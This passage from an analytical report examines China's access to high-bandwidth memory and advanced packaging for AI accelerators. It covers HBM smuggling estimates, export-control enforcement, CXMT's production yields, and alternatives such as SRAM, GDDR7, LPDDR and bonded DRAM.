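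The 430,000 is higher than the 280,000 above because Epoch thinks HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's accelerators, which left some of the stockpile for later. On these figures, about two-thirds of Huawei's HBM-equipped accelerators in 2026 still use foreign memory, but only about one in nine uses memory smuggled that year.

Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It takes the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, counts everything above a baseline as smuggled HBM, and converts that excess into gigabytes at $15 each. Faraday denies wrongdoing. The method could not detect smuggling through companies nobody has identified. Memory prices also rose steeply in 2026, which would raise a memory distributor's revenue even if it sold no more than before. The true number could be well above or below 80,000.

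Huawei would probably remain far behind Nvidia even if much more HBM were smuggled than estimated. In a scenario from Epoch, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, and its computing output that year rises from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 11%. Epoch thinks smuggling on that scale is implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost about $300 billion or more.

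The controls seem to have held back Huawei's production considerably. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM to use all of China's advanced logic capacity. Reaching that number would have required China to stop using those factories for phones and everything else, but Epoch's estimate of 750,000 accelerators with HBM is still far below it. Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That forecast looks too low for total Ascend production, mainly because Huawei turned to memory that the controls do not cover.

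Beijing's requests in trade talks are further evidence, since it presumably asked for what it needed most. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked Washington in 2025 to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

### HBM inside Nvidia's H200

An H200 contains 141 gigabytes of HBM3E in six stacks. A Chinese company with an approved order can therefore legally receive the same kind of memory that smugglers reportedly sell for $4,000 a stack. The memory adds to China's computing power, but it doesn't help Huawei make accelerators as long as it stays in the H200. This fits part of the US rationale for the sales, as AI Frontiers describes it, which is that Chinese companies that can get Nvidia's accelerators will be less interested in Huawei's, while the HBM controls keep Huawei's from catching up.

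Deliveries of H200s began slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China had begun to approve imports case by case. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 units, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

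Sales then rose for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the three months to 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

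Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They would contain 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E, about eleven times as many as in the 80,000 accelerators in Epoch's smuggling estimate. That number of chips is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia sales, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an accelerator's price. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of the chips as sold or the 600,000 figure is too high.

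If the chips are there, they are already in Chinese territory under US export law, and Beijing decides whether they go further. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That choice would keep more HBM out of China for now than the US licensing policy does. Beijing could change course quickly if Chinese AI companies persuaded it that they needed the computing power.

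Chinese companies can also use HBM abroad. Controls on HBM exports cannot stop a Chinese company from renting memory in a Malaysian data centre, because that memory never enters China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict such use abroad.

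### Enforcement

No government appears to have punished anyone, in any publicly known case, for diverting HBM to China. Samsung could legally sell HBM to many Chinese buyers before 31 December 2024, so they may have acquired much of the stockpile legally. The co-packaged shipments are harder to judge because BIS has not explained how to identify a package's dominant function. The Taiwanese flow seems to have ended after it became public, without any announced penalty.

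The nearest precedent is the Sophgo case, in which TSMC's logic dies reached Huawei. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC faced a $1 billion fine, about twice the $500 million they give for the whole wafer purchase, though they call it twice TSMC's profit. 한 reports that the US government also investigated TSMC and ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. The Information suggests that Samsung and SK Hynix could face similar scrutiny if their memory turns up in Chinese accelerators, even if they did not sell it to China themselves. An investigator would first have to establish when the memory left Korea, because stacks from the stockpile would look much the same as ones exported later.

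BIS has limited resources for such work, and it has also had to process the H200 applications. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information, 2026) cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve them faster. AI Frontiers urges Congress to fund the $303 million budget requested for the agency, a 60% increase, and to reward whistleblowers with money from the penalties. Whistleblowers could be especially useful against co-packaging, because employees of a design firm or packager would know that the processor was only there to get the memory through customs. But BIS would still need to show that the export was illegal, so it would help to define "dominant function" first.

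## How soon can China make its own HBM and packaging?

China already makes HBM in small quantities. Until 2027 or 2028, it will probably make less than its accelerator designers have been drawing from stockpiles of foreign HBM. Its stacks will be at least a generation behind Korea's. Packaging is less of an obstacle, because Chinese firms have long experience with it and can still import most of the machines.

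### Why HBM is hard to make

A memory maker first needs good DRAM dies. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor, and the maker has to shrink the cells without letting the charge leak away. HBM dies are harder to make than ordinary ones because they have to meet stricter performance requirements and are larger, which makes defects more likely. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only about 35% of CXMT's HBM dies pass testing on the wafer, compared with a normal yield of 85% to 90% for a mature process of the same generation. CXMT's next process will be even harder without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way to print chip features, though Micron managed an equivalent process without it.

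Making the vias, thinning the wafers and bonding the dies bring further risks, because thin dies crack and warp and heat strains the bonds. These losses accumulate as a stack gets taller, so a small difference in the success rate per layer matters a lot:

| Success rate per layer | Working stacks, 8 layers | Working stacks, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

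Wang and colleagues assume that 70% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks survive assembly, which works out to about 95.6% per layer. At that per-layer rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

The maker tests dies before stacking them and uses only those that pass, so bad dies don't compound in this way. At a 35% die yield, the overall yield is therefore 35% times 70%, or about 25%. If CXMT stacked untested dies instead, about one eight-layer stack in 4,400 would contain only good ones.

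Analysts disagree about which step is the main problem, but judging by Wang and colleagues' numbers, the DRAM dies seem to matter more than stacking. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only to 35%, whereas a normal die yield of 85% would raise it to about 60%. Wang and colleagues still call stacking the major obstacle, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* also warns that assembly could limit supply even if the dies are good.

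### CXMT in late 2026

The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city of Hefei launched CXMT in 2016, and the city's investment funds paid for about 80% of its first phase. According to Wang and colleagues, the company licensed patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German DRAM maker, and hired engineers from Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It did not make an annual profit until 2025. Investors who waited that long will probably also tolerate a few years of poor HBM yields.

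CXMT has been slow to produce HBM. In October 2025 DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, with large-scale production due in 2026. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E. At the end of August The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, meaning early batches made before customers have approved the product. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the accelerator designer Cambricon were testing samples and could use the memory in commercial products in 2027.

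Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on two unnamed people. They put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said limited production would begin within two months. One also said CXMT's memory performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E in tests, and would cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and one modified to raise the yield.

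At a 25% yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of stacks, if their dies are the same size. Reuters doesn't make clear whether its yields are for single dies or finished stacks. If they are for dies, the yield of finished stacks must be lower. But the range matches the 25% that Wang and colleagues modelled for finished HBM3 stacks four months earlier, so about 25% seems reasonable for now.

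#### Why CXMT makes so little

CXMT has plenty of DRAM wafer capacity. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* cites a forecast of 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 25,000 fewer than Micron. Wang and colleagues expect about 30,000 of those to go to HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Digital Today reports a plan for 60,000 wafers a month for HBM3, but the lower number fits better with reports of limited production.

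CXMT has good commercial reasons to hold back on HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives the company more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM, at higher profit margins. The shortage of ordinary memory lifted CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. They also report that, according to CXMT's filings, roughly 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, and that its plan for the 29.5 billion yuan it wants to raise on the stock market includes no HBM project. This doesn't prove that CXMT has no plans to expand HBM production, because a company at risk of US sanctions might prefer not to advertise such a project.

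Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT to allocate 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that the government is also pressing CXMT to share DRAM technology with the Chinese companies JHICC, Swaysure and XMC (a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC). JHICC makes some HBM2E on older processes, but TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes its output as small and suited mainly to testing and niche uses.

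The expansion also depends on equipment. Patel and colleagues say CXMT bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the US to put it on the Entity List. They say it can still get leading via-making equipment from Japan and can use older bonding machines, since running them slowly adds little to the cost. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment for HBM until 2026 or 2027, but will then struggle to raise output or move to newer generations. If that is right, 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 looks optimistic unless Japanese suppliers keep selling or Chinese toolmakers catch up.

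### Huawei's own-brand HBM

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use proprietary HBM, but it has not named the manufacturer. Its Ascend 950DT chip, due in the last quarter of 2026, will have 144 gigabytes of this memory, called HiZQ 2.0, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI finds from Huawei's documentation that the memory comes in four stacks. Each stack therefore supplies about 1 terabyte per second, which is between HBM3 (about 0.8) and HBM3E (about 1.2).

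CXMT is the obvious candidate to make China's HBM. Reuters' source placed its HBM3E in the same range, though closer to HBM3. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a nonstandard custom design, which could make up for some of the lost speed.

Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT with the same bandwidth. This version probably has four shorter stacks, with eight layers each instead of twelve. Epoch argues that it is not a 144-gigabyte chip with one broken stack, because such a chip would have 108 gigabytes and only 3 terabytes per second. Eight-layer stacks are the kind CXMT is best placed to make, which is decent circumstantial evidence for a Chinese supplier. But SK Hynix and Samsung make them too, so the memory could also have been smuggled.

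Huawei may also be using the term "HBM" loosely. TrendForce relayed a report that the Ascend 950PR, the cheaper model, would have HBM developed in-house. But the memory's bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second, and in a purported photograph it sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones.

### Will China make 7 million stacks in 2026?

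The best-known forecast of Chinese output comes from the AI Frontiers article of February 2026. Its authors, Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula, offered it as their own best guess and called it highly uncertain. They expected China to make about 7 million "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of the finished packages worked:

7,000,000 × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000 accelerators

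The sum works only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million single dies would make 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

Seven million stacks now looks far too high for 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted about 2 million from CXMT. Epoch's more recent estimate is lower. It expects 240,000 Ascend 950DTs to use Chinese-made HBM, which would take 960,000 stacks. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. Adding the other designers' share brings the total to about 1.2 million stacks in working accelerators. The "7 million dies" figure is therefore closer to Epoch's estimate when read literally than when read as 7 million stacks, the intended meaning.

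We can check these numbers against CXMT's wafers. The table below assumes that:

- CXMT's HBM capacity rises steadily between the year-end estimates from Wang and colleagues, starting from 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025.
- An accelerator is finished five months after its memory wafer enters the factory, as Epoch assumes.
- A wafer holds about 600 dies of 16 gigabits or 400 of the larger 24-gigabit dies, which gives the range in the last column.
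- Each stack has eight layers, and the yield stays at 25%.

| Year | HBM wafers in time for that year's accelerators | Stacks at a 25% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 111,000 | 1.4–2.1 million |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 4.8–7.2 million |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 9.1–13.6 million |

Epoch and the table both rely on SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates, so this is not independent evidence, but it helps explain the miss. At SK Hynix's 70% yield, the wafers for 2026 would give up to 5.8 million stacks, not far from the forecast. Grunewald and Akula may have been roughly right about capacity but much too optimistic about yield.

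The forecast could still come true a year late. Epoch estimates that Huawei had used about 7.6 million stockpiled HBM stacks by the end of 2025. CXMT could make nearly that many in 2027 even if its yield doesn't improve, but only if it more than triples its HBM wafer output on schedule. Huawei would also have to share those stacks with Cambricon, Alibaba and others.

### Chinese packaging

JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built their expertise over decades of packaging chips for other companies. JCET and Tongfu are now adding capacity to work on the memory itself, making vias and stacking dies on wafers from CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this work themselves. A control aimed only at CXMT would therefore miss the production steps done at JCET and Tongfu.

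Huawei also chose the same two firms for CoWoS-type packaging, which joins memory to logic, and XMC for HBM, according to a DIGITIMES report relayed in Wccftech's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026*. DIGITIMES separately reported that SJ Semiconductor has Huawei orders too. It isn't clear how Huawei divides the work among them.

Huawei's products are better evidence of what its packagers can do. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks, and the dies and stacks together cover roughly 2,100 square millimetres. Packaging them together takes considerable skill, but the largest packages TSMC mass-produces are more than twice the size.

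None of the packagers seems to publish how many such packages it makes, so any estimate is rough. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025. If 80% of packages worked and each interposer wafer supplied about 20 packages, Huawei's partners would have needed around 3,400 wafers a month, or about a twentieth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The partners may have had more capacity than this, since a memory shortage would have left some of it idle.

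Most of the tools are foreign. According to Epoch, the main suppliers include DISCO of Japan for grinding and dicing, EV Group of Austria for bonding wafers and Besi of the Netherlands for hybrid bonding. Epoch finds few export controls on these steps. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Epoch calls such sales a noisy signal, but the increase fits with Chinese firms preparing for more difficult packaging. Chinese alternatives are at an earlier stage. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether another company, U-Precision, sells its HBM tools commercially.

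Huawei's accelerators will soon become much harder to package. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but Epoch expects the better manufacturing process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. If the rest of the gain came entirely from more silicon, the 970 would need about 3.3 times the 950's logic area. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so the 970 would need around 2,700 square millimetres, twice as much as the 910C, not counting memory. A package that large is harder to make and wastes more good parts when it fails. Huawei eventually plans to bond logic dies on top of each other, but Epoch doesn't expect this in an Ascend until 2030.

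### Memory, packaging or logic?

Memory is probably the main limit on Chinese accelerator output today. Epoch and SemiAnalysis both reach this conclusion, and Reuters' sources said Chinese designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise production. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs have risen.

Other sources put more emphasis on the supply of logic dies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* argues that SMIC's capacity and yields will determine how many accelerators Cambricon can make, and that memory is a further problem. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned for at most 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. At two dies per accelerator, that would be enough for 800,000 Ascends, but Epoch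 expects 1.5 million.

SMIC seems to have enough capacity for Huawei even with very poor yields. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C. If only one in five worked, each wafer would still supply 16 dies, enough for eight accelerators. Making 1.5 million accelerators would then take about 15,600 wafers a month, roughly a quarter of SMIC's forecast capacity. Huawei's product range also suggests that it has enough logic dies. Half of its expected output for 2026 is the 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT but much slower memory. Huawei would probably make some 950PRs anyway because they suit processing prompts, but if it were short of logic dies, it would have less reason to put so many of them in the weaker product.

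Cambricon may be in a different position, because it has to compete with Huawei and phone-chip designers for SMIC's wafers. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. The shortage could be in logic, memory or both.

There is little sign that packaging limits output now, but it could later if CXMT's yields improve quickly while Huawei moves to much larger packages. Epoch assumes that memory remains the limit until 2028 and notes that its forecasts would be too high if packaging or logic ran short first.

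More memory alone would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that this gap will shrink to 11 times in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, because SMIC cannot match TSMC's newer processes. The computing power Huawei produces with Chinese-made HBM would therefore be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories use 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Even then, Epoch expects Huawei to produce only 12% to 18% as much computing power as Nvidia does in 2028.

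## Can an AI accelerator do without HBM or CoWoS?

An AI accelerator can do without HBM for some work, but this usually requires many more chips or makes it much slower. CoWoS is easier to replace because other packaging processes can join HBM to a logic die. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that all leading accelerators for training and running generative AI used HBM. Nvidia has since put an accelerator without HBM into full production, but sells it for use alongside GPUs that have HBM.

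Designers would be looking for substitutes for HBM even without export controls, because it is expensive. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Ma and Patterson of Google calculate that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of a gigabyte of DDR4, an ordinary server memory, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging in the long run.

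### Substitutes for HBM

#### On-chip SRAM

SRAM is memory built from transistors on the logic die itself. It is very fast because data travels only a short distance, but each bit takes up far more silicon than in DRAM. The Groq 3 LPU has only 500 megabytes of SRAM, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* compares this with the Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes and 22 terabytes per second. The LPU has about seven times the bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of the capacity.

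TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hire its core team. The racks were in full production by August 2026. Nvidia cites a benchmark in which they ran a 31-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens per second, four times as fast as the nearest alternative.

Cerebras, an American chip company, makes each processor from an entire wafer. The latest version has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 43,200 terabytes per second, according to ServeTheHome. Cerebras put three of these wafers into its CS-4 system, which it planned to start shipping in the third quarter of 2026 (Cerebras, 2026). *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) forecasts that the system will give each user nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, compared with a realistic 100 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs,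 the generation before Rubin.

Large models are hard to fit into so little memory. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to run with a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The operator would have to spend over $20 million and supply about a megawatt of power before getting any output. Ma and Patterson point out that language models soon outgrew the SRAM on Groq's and Cerebras's chips, so both companies had to add external DRAM.

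SRAM also suits some parts of a model better than others. Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026) argues that it works well for the feed-forward layers, whose weights have a fixed size, but badly for attention, which has to read a key-value cache that grows with the conversation. Qualcomm is promoting a rival design, but Nvidia divides the work the same way, assigning prompts and attention to the Rubin GPUs and the feed-forward layers to the Groq chips, according to a passage quoted by SemiWiki. Cerebras likewise suggests pairing the CS-4 with AMD or Amazon accelerators, which have HBM, to process the prompts. Buying SRAM accelerators therefore often means buying HBM as well.

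#### Graphics memory

GDDR7, the memory in current gaming cards, sits on the circuit board around the processor and needs no interposer. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes. It has 512 data lines, each carrying 28 gigabits per second:

512 × 28 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,790 gigabytes per second

That is more than half the bandwidth of an H100. But the processor is much weaker than a data-centre GPU's. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) says that the RTX 5090 and its workstation relative, the RTX PRO 6000, have only 20% of the B200's arithmetic speed. It also reports that Nvidia placed very large orders for the RTX PRO line, originally to sell in China while it could not get licences for the H20. Nvidia evidently thought Chinese customers would accept graphics memory if they could not have HBM.

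Nvidia also designed a data-centre chip around GDDR7. The Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, was to have 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. It needed neither HBM nor CoWoS, and Nvidia intended it only for processing prompts.

#### Low-power DRAM

LPDDR, the memory in phones, offers a lot of capacity but little bandwidth. According to TrendForce's *Qualcomm Targets NVIDIA, AMD with LPDDR-Based AI Chips* (2025), Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 accelerators have up to 768 gigabytes of it, but heat could affect their durability.

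By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, a 16-gigabyte LPDDR5 module supplies 51 gigabytes per second and uses 3 watts, while a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack supplies 1,638 gigabytes per second and uses 40 watts. Matching the stack's bandwidth would take 32 modules. These would hold more than ten times as much data but use 96 watts, and the designer would have to find room for all their connections.

If Qualcomm's memory provides 51 gigabytes per second for every 16 gigabytes of capacity, its 768 gigabytes would supply about 2.4 terabytes per second, a ninth of Rubin's bandwidth. The figure could be higher if Qualcomm uses faster LPDDR, or lower if several memory dies share a connection. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably uses similar memory, has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second.

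#### DRAM bonded onto logic

A designer can also stack DRAM directly on the logic die and join the two by hybrid bonding. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives a spacing of 3 micrometres between connections, or about 110,000 connections per square millimetre. The vias in HBM are 40 micrometres apart, which allows about 625 per square millimetre. The shorter path also reduces the energy needed to read each bit by 77% to 83%.

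Capacity is again the weakness. *MemExplorer* (2026) lists a single bonded layer with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, as much as a whole B200, but a capacity of only 1 gigabyte. Adding layers increases capacity, but Ma and Patterson warn that a stack of memory and logic has less surface through which to lose heat. They suggest running the logic at a lower clock speed and voltage. This does little harm to text generation, because the logic die is mostly idle then, but it would slow training and prompt processing.

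The American start-up d-Matrix presented an accelerator of this kind, called Raptor, at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 (ServeTheHome, *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Each card has 32 gigabytes of memory. According to HotHardware, d-Matrix runs large models on clusters of, for example, 72 linked cards, with a combined bandwidth in the petabytes per second. If 72 cards supply one petabyte per second, each supplies about 14 terabytes per second.

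Chinese companies are interested in bonded DRAM because they cannot easily get HBM. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) relays a Korean report that CXMT is turning to custom 3D DRAM and that Chinese firms already have several sample chips and active customer projects. Samsung and SK Hynix are more cautious because they have a profitable business to protect. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that another Chinese firm, DFSX, is working on a similar combination of memory and logic.

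It is unclear whether these designs can match HBM, or what their yields will be in volume production. But the US equipment controls don't cover hybrid bonding machines, so this route avoids some of the obstacles to making HBM. Washington could add those machines later.

High-bandwidth flash is a more distant possibility. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix has joined its development. Ma and Patterson expect one stack to hold 512 gigabytes and supply data as fast as an HBM4 stack. Because flash wears out with repeated writing, it could store a model's weights but not its key-value caches, so an accelerator would still need some DRAM.

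### One model on each kind of chip

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, takes up 335 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per parameter, according to Patel, Nishball and Chen. The table gives the number of chips needed to hold it and their combined bandwidth. The bandwidths for Qualcomm and d-Matrix are the rough estimates above.

| Chip | Type of memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips needed | Combined bandwidth (TB/s) |
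|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 141 | 4.8 | 3 | 14 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX (2025 design) | GDDR7 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 32 | 1.8 | 11 | 20 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR | 768 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| d-Matrix Raptor | Bonded DRAM | 32 | 14 | 11 | 150 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 | 150 | 670 | 100,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | SRAM | 44 | 43,200 | 8 | 346,000 |

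These numbers are minimums, because users' key-value caches need memory too. Two Rubins have 241 gigabytes left over for caches, while eleven RTX 5090s have 17.

Eleven gaming cards have more combined bandwidth than three H200s, but combined bandwidth is only useful if the chips can all read at the same time. The simplest way to divide a model is to give each chip some of the layers, so every token passes through the chips in turn and a single user gets the speed of one chip. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters, or 18.5 gigabytes, for each token, which limits a single user to about 97 tokens per second on RTX 5090s and about 1,200 on Rubins.

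An operator could instead split every layer across all the cards, but the cards would then have to exchange results many times per token. Rubin's links for this carry 14.4 terabits per second, according to Patel and colleagues. The CPX was to have about 1, and gaming cards have less.

Gaming cards also need about three times as much power as Rubins for each terabyte per second of bandwidth. At 575 watts each, eleven RTX 5090s use about 6.3 kilowatts. Two Rubins use up to 4.6 kilowatts and have more than twice the bandwidth of the eleven cards.

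SRAM has the opposite problem, with more bandwidth than most users need and a very high minimum price. If 40 Cerebras wafers cost over $20 million, each costs over $500,000 and the eight in the table cost over $4 million. Patel and colleagues' figures imply a little under $80,000 for each Rubin GPU, including its share of the cluster, so two would cost about $160,000. The eight wafers would cost at least 25 times as much as the two GPUs, but they can also produce tokens far faster, and some customers pay extra for that.

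They also use much more logic silicon. Eight wafers could instead provide several hundred large logic dies, while two Rubins contain only four. China has less access to advanced logic than Nvidia does, so replacing HBM with SRAM would replace one scarce input with another.

### Prompts, text generation and training

Processing prompts is the easiest job to do without HBM. The CPX was to have 60% of Rubin's arithmetic speed but only a tenth of its bandwidth, and its memory would have cost a fifth as much. Patel and colleagues estimated that a Rubin GPU processing prompts wastes $0.90 an hour on memory it barely uses. A developer who switched to GDDR7 for this work would lose some speed per chip but might well pay less per prompt.

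Nvidia's later decisions make this less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the CPX was missing from the company's plans in March 2026. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported in September that Nvidia had revived it with 168 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of GDDR7, with production planned from early 2027. If Kuo is right, Nvidia chose HBM for a prompt processor during an HBM shortage, plausibly because long prompts and their caches need more memory than the original design had. Kuo also says that prompts now account for over half the work of running models, so a country short of HBM could save a lot of it by using other memory for prompts.

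HBM is harder to replace for generating text. A chip with GDDR7 or LPDDR has roughly a tenth of Rubin's bandwidth, so it produces tokens at about a tenth of the speed when bandwidth is the limit. The gap is smaller for a developer whose best alternative is an H200, because the CPX design had about 40% of the H200's bandwidth. SRAM and bonded DRAM can be faster than HBM, but only if the developer buys enough chips to hold the model.

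Training needs far more memory than running the same model. A common setup keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, including the running statistics that guide each update, compared with the half byte used in the table. For DeepSeek V3 that comes to about 10.7 terabytes, not counting each layer's intermediate results. This would fill 38 Rubins, 335 RTX 5090s, 244 Cerebras wafers or over 21,000 Groq chips. Developers can keep some of the data in external memory, but then they must move it in and out. The chips also have to exchange updates constantly, which is difficult for gaming cards with slow links. HotHardware says Raptor is not suited to training enormous frontier models either.

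The claim that HBM is effectively mandatory therefore holds up well for training frontier models and for serving large models cheaply to many users. It is too strong for processing prompts, and it is wrong for generating text at very high speed, where SRAM accelerators already outperform GPUs with HBM.

### Getting round CoWoS

A design without HBM usually avoids CoWoS as well. Patel and colleagues describe the GDDR7 version of the CPX as a single die in a conventional package, which many OSATs can assemble. Bonded DRAM also needs no interposer, but it relies on hybrid bonding, which is itself a demanding form of advanced packaging.

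Designers can keep HBM and connect it using an alternative to TSMC's own CoWoS. Intel's Data Center GPU Max, launched in 2023, uses Intel's EMIB bridges to connect 128 gigabytes of HBM2E. Samsung used its I-Cube interposer process to package Baidu's first Kunlun accelerator, which went into production in 2020. Huawei's Chinese packagers also join HBM to logic in the Ascend 910C. TSMC's OSAT partners are adding CoWoS-type capacity.

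None of these processes necessarily makes the accelerator slower, since the same HBM can run at the same speed if the wiring is good enough. The main drawbacks are redesign, delay and wasted parts. Suppose TSMC successfully packages 95% of a design and a less experienced company manages 80%. Each working accelerator from the second company would then use up 19% more logic and memory. That is expensive, but much less damaging than losing nine-tenths of the bandwidth.

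The largest packages are harder to move to another supplier, because TSMC may be the only company mass-producing them. A designer who left TSMC might have to split a very large accelerator into two smaller packages, and data would then move more slowly between the halves.

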